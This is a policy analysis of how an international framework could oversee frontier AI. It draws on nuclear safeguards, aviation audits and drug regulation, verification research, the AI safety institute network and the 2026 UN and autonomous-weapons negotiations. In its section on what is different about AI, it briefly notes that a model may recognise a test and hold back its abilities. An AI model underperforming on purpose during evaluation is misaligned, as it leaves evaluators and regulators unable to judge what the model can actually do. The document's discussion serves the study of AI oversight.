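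A state under full safeguards declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Operators keep accounts, and inspectors visit to count containers, weigh them, measure radiation and take samples. They then compare the accounts with what is there:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 89 kg, they have to find out whether someone took the missing kilogram or the difference comes from measurement error or residue in the pipes. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

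This method works well for material that a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under safeguards. States responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The European Union regards a full safeguards agreement plus this protocol as the current standard for verification.

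In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 sites. This work costs more than €150 million a year, most of which member states pay through compulsory contributions. Countries with very little nuclear material can have a lighter arrangement, but the IAEA can no longer draw a conclusion about those that still use the original version of that arrangement.

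Iran is an example of a state refusing inspection. The IAEA's governing board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites later that month. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. In January 2026 the agency warned that without reports and access it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards legally untenable, according to an IAEA (2026) report.

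The IAEA has not been able to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. If all of it is at 60% enrichment, the highest level Iran has produced, it contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's yardstick for a bomb. The board passed another resolution on 10 June. Five months later, the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

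The IAEA's board can refer a state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 but have not reopened the sites to inspectors. The inspectors could not force entry, but they could tell other governments exactly what they no longer knew. An AI overseer would need the same freedom to announce that a developer had refused access and that the overseer could not vouch for a model.

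Iran's reply is also relevant to AI. A government that fears sabotage will hesitate to tell an international body where its largest data centres are and how it protects them, since a leak could help an attacker. Inspectors would need strict secrecy rules before the United States or China let them in.

### Medicine: borrowing another regulator's judgement

National and regional authorities regulate medicines, and there is no world regulator. A company that wants to sell a new drug tests it on patients and sends the data to each authority, whose own experts decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use. A company that refuses to hand over the data cannot get approval to sell the drug. The authorities can also inspect factories and clinical trial sites, and the company has to keep reporting side effects after the drug goes on sale.

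Much of this system followed the thalidomide disaster. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative, which many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Several governments then tightened their drug laws, and from 1962 American companies had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

Countries began to align their requirements much later. In 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. It writes guidelines on how to test a drug's quality, safety and effectiveness, which regulators apply under their own laws. In 2000 it agreed on a common format for applications, so a company can submit nearly the same file in many countries. AI developers have no such format for test results, and it would be one of the cheapest parts of Guterres's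 framework to create.

In medicine, smaller regulators rely on larger ones. Under a World Health Organization (WHO) procedure, companies can let the WHO share its confidential assessments of their medicines with national authorities, which aim to decide within 90 days whether to approve them. CARICOM countries go further by sharing a Caribbean Regulatory System. Its staff check that a medicine is the same product that a trusted regulator has approved, then recommend it to member governments, which make the final decision.

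Barbados could treat AI models similarly. A regional office would confirm that the model on offer, including its safeguards, is the version that a trusted institute tested. If that institute makes an error, everyone who relies on its evaluation repeats it, so at least two institutes should independently test the most dangerous abilities.

Drug companies pay a large part of the cost of regulating medicines. In the United States, the fee for a full new drug application is more than $4 million. Critics worry that regulators become too eager to please the industry that funds them. But companies pay a public authority they did not choose, which is better than letting them hire their own examiners. A similar fee could pay for testing frontier AI models.

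### The three systems compared

| | Aviation | Nuclear energy | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | A government's ability to oversee aviation | Whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use | Whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks |
| Who has access | ICAO auditors, under a standard agreement with each state | IAEA inspectors, under safeguards agreements | National regulators, under domestic law |
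| Who pays | Member states | Member states | Companies and taxpayers |
| What the sanction is | A poor public score; other states restrict flights | Referral to the Security Council | Refusal or withdrawal of approval |
| How long it took | 55 years from the Chicago Convention to mandatory audits | 40 years from the agency's founding to the Additional Protocol | 28 years from the American reform to the council on common guidelines |

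Governments could develop oversight of AI faster than they did for aviation, nuclear energy and medicine, because they can copy methods that took decades to invent. But in all three fields, governments accepted more scrutiny because of disasters or exposed failures, and copying the methods does not give them the same reason to accept scrutiny of AI.

### What is different about AI

Nuclear accounting depends on uranium being physical, so that any removed from a site shows up as a loss in its inventory. An AI model's weights are a file, which an employee could copy without causing such a loss. Inspectors could count the specialised chips used to train and run the strongest models, because these are physical and few companies can make them. Counting chips would show roughly how much computing a developer could do, but not what it used the chips for. It also would not reveal a stolen model,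 since running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original.

AI capabilities are harder to measure than an audit score or a quantity of plutonium. Evaluators can show that a model is able to break into a test network by getting it to do so, but if they fail, the model may lack the ability, they may have used poor tools, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem because a trial of 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one in 50,000, so they keep monitoring drugs after approval. AI evaluators would have to do the same with models, which is one reason incident reporting matters as much as testing before release.

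An AI treaty could cover private developers in the same way that nuclear agreements cover private plant operators. Companies run many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects. The state accepts the inspections in an agreement, and its domestic law requires the operator to admit the inspectors.

Frequent updates are a more serious problem for any system that approves a fixed product. The US Food and Drug Administration already has a partial solution for AI software in medical devices. A company can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Under a similar rule for frontier models, a developer could fix small errors freely but would have to call evaluators back before giving a model new tools or loosening a safeguard. The rule would work less well for abilities that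 nobody predicted.

### Verifying a promise about AI

Researchers have begun to work out how one government could check another's promises about AI without learning its commercial or military secrets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or secret data centres. Some, such as satellite images and records of energy use, need no cooperation. Others require a state to admit inspectors, or require chips that report their location or activity.

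Satellites and energy records can help locate a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a dangerous model or serving customers. Verifiers need evidence from inside the data centre for that. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes one method. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors could later repeat small parts of it to check that the record matched the fingerprints.

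A fingerprint here is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one number in the file gives a different code. Fingerprints could also show whether a developer has swapped a model's weights since it was tested. Suppose an institute tests a model and records the fingerprint of its weights. Six months later, an inspector uses trusted equipment in the developer's data centre to calculate the fingerprint of the model that customers are using. If the codes match, the developer has not swapped the weights, and the inspector never needs to see them. The check would not cover changes outside the weights, such as new tools or weaker filters, so the evaluators would have to record those too.

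*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Using several layers makes sense because a government might defeat any one of them. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies involved.

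Most of this research concerns strict limits on training or deployment, and Guterres asked for less. Evaluators can use documents, interviews and access to the model to check whether a developer published its test results or reported an incident on time. Governments could therefore begin oversight without special chips, as long as they did not claim it could detect a developer determined to cheat.

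### The network of AI safety institutes

The closest thing to an international evaluator today is the network of government testing institutes that the Paris Call signatories want to use. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them. The network has no treaty and no authority over developers.

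Its early joint exercises tested evaluation methods more than models. In the first, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to add false information when working from a text. Because the model is downloadable, they could all examine the same system without special permission.

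Singapore led the second exercise, which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes. Participants tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Both people and another AI model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated grader varied by language and type of harm. A poor country would therefore need to check an automated grader in its own language before replacing human graders with it.

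The third exercise moved on to AI agents, as *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains. One part covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and another covered cyberattacks. The participants deliberately focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models. Agents are harder to compare because they take many steps and may reach the same result by different routes. An agent that runs out of time while trying to steal a password is more worrying than one that refuses to try, although a simple score would be the same for both.

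These exercises are good evidence that institutes from different regions can agree on test conditions. They provide little evidence that the network could oversee a frontier developer, because the institutes chose the models and the timing, and no company's release depended on the results.

Access to unreleased commercial models depends on agreements between individual institutes and companies. In 2025, for example, OpenAI gave the British institute versions of its models that do not refuse dangerous requests, along with unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. The institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses. But most governments have no such agreement, and no common rule governs how much time evaluators get or whether they may publish their findings.

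### Four designs for the framework's oversight

#### Peer review of states

Every few years, each government would report on how it oversees AI, and experts from other countries would question it. Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, already review one another's reactor safety this way. A General Assembly resolution or a voluntary declaration would be enough to start the AI reviews, along with a common questionnaire, a small secretariat and travel money for poorer countries.

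Peer review is cheap and would probably be the easiest design for Washington and Beijing to accept, but it would also be the weakest, because diplomats tend to be polite to governments that will soon be reviewing theirs, and nobody would test a model. Publishing the reports and the questions and letting outside researchers submit evidence would help.

#### Shared evaluations

National institutes would test models to common standards and let other governments rely on the results, as medical regulators do. The arrangement would need a standard file of test results, agreements to protect secrets, and at least two or three institutes that others trusted. It would also need a way to confirm that customers received the version the institutes had tested. Fees from developers could pay for the work, and regional offices could adapt the results for small states.

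Of the four designs, this one would give Barbados the most practical help for the least money, and much of it could grow out of the existing network. Its weak point is access, because companies could withdraw from testing whenever they liked unless a country with frontier developers made it compulsory.

#### International audits of national oversight

An international body would audit governments as ICAO does, and other states would attach consequences to the results. Trager and colleagues proposed a version of this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). The organisation they proposed would certify countries whose AI rules met international standards, and its members could refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries.

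This design would need standards specific enough to audit, a standard agreement that lets auditors in, published scores, and large markets willing to act on them. The workload would be manageable because so few countries have frontier developers. ICAO's 20 activities a year are too few for 193 states, but an AI body doing the same number could visit each country with frontier developers more than once a year. It could check other countries less often and on fewer points, mainly on how they buy and use AI.

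The auditors would have to examine a national evaluator's work as well as the law. They might, for example, pick one recent model and follow its file from the first test to the release decision. Otherwise a government with a strong law but too few inspectors to enforce it could score well.

#### An inspecting agency

An agency with its own inspectors could examine developers and data centres directly, and would come closest to the standard Guterres described to the Security Council. His advisory body considered an international AI agency in 2024 but did not recommend creating one at that stage. It thought states might need an institution with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The institution Norway and Finland want states to explore could develop in this direction or stay closer to an auditor.

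An inspecting agency would need binding agreements with the countries that host frontier developers, above all the United States and China. It would also need steady funding that no single country could cut off, reliable ways to protect model weights, and inspectors whose skills could earn them far more at the companies they inspect. Governments would have to decide in advance how to respond if someone refuses an inspection. Referring the matter to the Security Council would be of little use against a permanent member, which could veto any action.

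Both countries are recognised nuclear-weapon states and do not have to accept IAEA safeguards, but each has voluntarily opened some civilian nuclear facilities to the agency while excluding military ones. Each could similarly open one commercial data centre and let engineers from both sides try to defeat the monitoring equipment before anyone relied on it.

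## Whether a framework can be agreed by late 2027

Whether governments can meet Guterres's deadline of late November 2027 depends largely on whether they choose a binding form of oversight. UN members can finish a non-binding text on digital technology in under a year, but their last treaty in the field took five years.

### How long comparable texts took

| Text | Start | End | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
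| Global Digital Compact | September 2021, when Guterres proposed it | September 2024 | Annex to a General Assembly resolution, non-binding | The Assembly adopted it without a vote after three years |
| Resolution 79/325 | September 2024, when the compact called for a panel and a dialogue | August 2025 | General Assembly resolution | The Assembly created both bodies after 11 months |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | December 2019 | December 2024 | Treaty, binding on states that join | The Assembly adopted it without a vote after five years; it needs 40 ratifications |
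| Talks on autonomous weapons | November 2013 | Unfinished | Undecided | After 13 years, experts have two more years to draft an instrument |

The compact took three years, but governments spent most of that time on consultations. Sweden and Zambia, which led the final talks, released the first full draft on 1 April 2024, and the Assembly adopted the compact less than six months later. The negotiators had to finish by September because leaders were meeting in New York to adopt it. Guterres set a date for the AI framework in Bridgetown, but no summit is scheduled to adopt it.

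Resolution 79/325 is a less encouraging precedent than it first appears, because governments had already agreed in the compact to create a panel and a dialogue. They spent the 11 months on details such as the number of members. Governments have not yet agreed that there should be a risk management framework at all.

The Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed, took even less time. Negotiations lasted about three months, and the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in March 2024. It encouraged governments to promote safe AI outside the military but didn't assign anyone to check whether they did.

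The cybercrime convention shows that a majority can start a process the United States opposes. The General Assembly launched the talks by 79 votes to 60, with the United States voting against. The negotiating committee could adopt a text by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, which gave opponents a reason to bargain, and the United States eventually joined the consensus. The talks took five years, partly because of the pandemic, but even without it they would have taken far longer than one year.

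If two governments offered in January 2027 to lead talks on the AI framework, they could publish a draft in March and have eight months to negotiate it. The compact's negotiators had less time for their draft, so a short, non-binding text is feasible, though a treaty on oversight is not.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments discuss them mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

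The parties agreed in November 2013 to start discussing lethal autonomous weapons. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2019 the group had produced eleven non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2021 the parties failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument, and the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript.

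The parties met in Geneva that November to decide what to do next. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted governments to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

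The United States preferred voluntary norms. It had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. Its objections to the rules of procedure also forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, according to *Why have UN efforts to regulate ‘killer robots’ stalled?* (2026), which Grenada Chronicle reprinted from Al Jazeera.

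EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. The Guardian's sources listed China, Iran, Ukraine and European and NATO states as supporters, but they cannot have meant every NATO member, because the United States, Britain and Turkey are members. China's support may also be limited, because in earlier papers it defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that few real systems would qualify.

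The talks ended on 21 November, and the parties gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The parties will not decide whether the text is binding until the experts have drafted it, and the experts must also work by consensus.

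The Swiss government called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Both have a point, because the experts must now draft an instrument, which was not their task before, but the United States or Russia can still stop it from becoming law.

The outcome also shows that a Secretary-General's deadline can have little effect. In July 2023, Guterres asked states to conclude a binding instrument on these weapons by 2026. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reported that he urged the Geneva delegates by video to move towards negotiating one. The delegates missed his deadline, and two days later in Bridgetown he set a new one for the AI framework.

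### What the weapons talks predict for the framework

The 13 years are a poor guide to how long a non-binding civilian text would take. Much of the delay came from the consensus rule, whereas the General Assembly can adopt a text by vote. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on the same weapons by 166 votes to three, with Russia against. Most of the argument in Geneva was about legal force, which Gill has already ruled out for the framework. The United States prefers voluntary norms, which are close to what he described.

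Military secrecy made agreement harder too. A government may accept common tests for a chatbot but refuse to discuss how its drones choose targets. Leaving weapons out of the framework should therefore save time, and the expert group can discuss them separately until 2028. But the group's mandate does not cover other military uses. An AI system that analyses intelligence without selecting and attacking targets itself would fall outside both sets of talks.

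The weapons talks are a better guide to what could happen to independent oversight. The countries with the most advanced technology were the most reluctant to accept limits, and the majority got a text adopted by postponing the hardest decision. Drafters of the AI framework could likewise meet the deadline by agreeing on test formats and leaving oversight, the part of the request that would most constrain developers, to a later working group.

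The eleven principles of 2019 show that early agreement on principles does not always lead to quick agreement on obligations. The expert group agreed on them within two years of its first meeting, and the United States and Russia both accepted them. Seven years later, armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Sudan, and governments still disagree about whether any new rule should be binding.

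The AI framework has worse prospects in one respect, because the United States voted against the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, whereas it took part in the weapons talks and joined the final consensus.

### Who would carry the proposal

Guterres leaves office on 31 December, and the Security Council has not chosen a successor. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints a Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation. A candidate needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Council tests support through secret straw polls. It does not publish the results, but they usually leak.

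The Security Council held its first straw poll on secretary-general candidates on 30 July and its tenth on 30 November. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, led the tenth with 11 votes in favour and four against, according to leaked results in People's Daily Online's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Two of the four votes against her came from permanent members, either of which could block her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana each had eight votes in favour, one short of the nine required.

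The Security Council's choice of the next Secretary-General is slow by recent standards. In 2016 it settled on Guterres in early October, after six straw polls. *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* (Massoud, 2026) reported that the American ambassador urged candidates without enough support to "step aside". The Charter has no procedure for filling the vacancy if the deadlock lasts into January. In 1950 the General Assembly dealt with a similar deadlock by keeping the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, in office for three more years. A shorter extension for Guterres would at least keep him working on the framework he proposed.

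Reports on the straw polls do not mention the candidates' views on AI, so their records are the best guide. Grynspan's is the most relevant. When UNCTAD published its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, she called for stronger international cooperation so that countries could create a global AI framework together. That is close to what Guterres later asked for, although she was speaking mainly about development and inequality. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who was still a candidate at the sixth straw poll in October (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 6th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026), runs the IAEA and knows better than the other candidates what inspectors can and cannot do.

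A candidate's nationality is weaker evidence, because a Secretary-General is not supposed to represent a country. Still, Guyana belongs to CARICOM, whose members would gain from shared testing, and the United Arab Emirates has invested heavily in AI data centres. Candidates also have reason to be vague on this subject during the selection process, because one who promised international oversight of AI companies would risk an American veto.

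A successor who liked the proposal would still need a government to sponsor it, since a Secretary-General cannot submit a draft resolution. Neither allAfrica's report from Bridgetown nor Xinhua's account of the Security Council debate the next day mentions a state offering to sponsor it. Sponsors also recruit supporters, propose wording and keep negotiating through the night, as the seven governments behind the weapons treaty did. Barbados, Norway and Finland are the obvious candidates for the AI framework. A commitment from any of them early in 2027 would probably have more effect on whether the deadline is met than the choice of Secretary-General.

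### What a year means for the technology

AI will change a great deal while governments negotiate. METR's estimate in November 2026 was that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR measures it mostly on software tasks. If *d* is the doubling time in months, growth over a year is:

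Growth in one year = 2<sup>12/*d*</sup>

With *d* at 3.6 months, task length doubles about 3.3 times a year, which is roughly tenfold growth. The best public models in November could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. At that rate they would reach about 270 hours by the deadline, or nearly seven working weeks.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so growth to 27 hours over 20 months implies an average doubling time of 4.2 months, although METR has changed its tasks since then. In July the Scientific Panel gave a range of four to seven months.

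| Doubling time | Growth in one year | A 27-hour horizon becomes | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 270 hours | 100 times |
| 4.2 months | 7 times | 200 hours | 50 times |
| 7 months | 3 times | 90 hours | 11 times |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the technology would be different from the one governments began discussing. The trend could also speed up or slow down. Longer horizons matter for safety because an agent that can work alone for weeks can do more between human checks, and because evaluators need longer tests to find out what it can do. But a tenfold longer horizon does not make a model ten times as dangerous, since a long task may be harmless, such as rewriting payroll software.

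### Thresholds that governments can update

At this pace, a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Suppose negotiators decided in December 2026 to require an independent evaluation for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. At the fastest rate, the best models would pass that mark in late January, before a draft existed. A threshold of 200 hours would last until about early October, still before the deadline. Weaker and cheaper models would then pass the threshold too, and evaluators would soon have far more models to test than the drafters intended.

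Drafters could set the threshold relative to the best models of the day, so that it rose as those models improved. That would keep the workload steady, but a model would escape scrutiny once rivals overtook it, even if it could still help someone attack a bank. For the most dangerous abilities, an absolute limit makes more sense, however many models exceed it.

A better solution is to put the rules that should last in the main text and the tests and numbers, which will need regular updates, in a technical annex. The main text could require independent evaluators to test models with certain dangerous abilities, and specify who may decide how to measure those abilities. If the network of AI safety institutes revised the annex every six months, time horizons growing at METR's rate would increase about threefold between revisions, which is manageable.

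Governments have accepted this arrangement before, even in a binding treaty. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten existing limits for every party without new ratification. The European Commission can also change the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act without rewriting the law. The difficulty is political, because whoever revises the annex controls much of the framework. The United States would probably want a say over revisions, and giving every government a veto would cause the same delays as in the weapons talks.

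### A fast, thin agreement or a slower, binding one

The argument for a fast agreement is that AI is developing quickly. If a treaty took as long as the cybercrime convention, governments would finish it in late 2031 and then wait for ratifications. A short text in 2027 could give governments common definitions, a format for test results and a way to share incident reports while these were still relevant. Much of the material already exists in the Paris Call and the institutes' joint exercises. National parliaments could also copy the definitions into their own laws without waiting for other countries.

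Under such a text, a developer could refuse an evaluation, and its government would break no obligation by allowing the refusal. Governments might also treat the agreement as proof that they had dealt with the problem, which would make the next step harder.

A binding agreement could require states to make their developers give evaluators access. It would also be more likely to survive a change of government, since a new president can ignore a declaration without legal consequences but has to withdraw openly from a treaty. It would give competing countries more reason to believe each other's promises, provided someone could verify them.

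Negotiating a treaty would take time and could also lead to a weaker framework. The United States and China would have the strongest bargaining position because the other countries need them most. Negotiators might weaken every obligation to get them to join and still fail. Governments are also more cautious about wording that binds them, so a treaty can end up containing less ambitious commitments than a declaration would.

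The ozone agreements show that an agreement with few obligations can lead to a stronger one. In 1985 governments signed a convention that committed them mainly to do research and exchange information, and two years later they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were being developed, and scientists had just discovered the hole over Antarctica. AI also has few leading developers, but nobody has a substitute for frontier models that would let those companies keep their profits.

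A treaty by late 2027 is out of reach, so governments lose little by starting with the thin version, as long as it does not rule out the stronger one. To reduce that risk, they could set a date in the thin version for deciding whether to make independent evaluation compulsory, and ask the institutes to report before then on which developers had refused them access.
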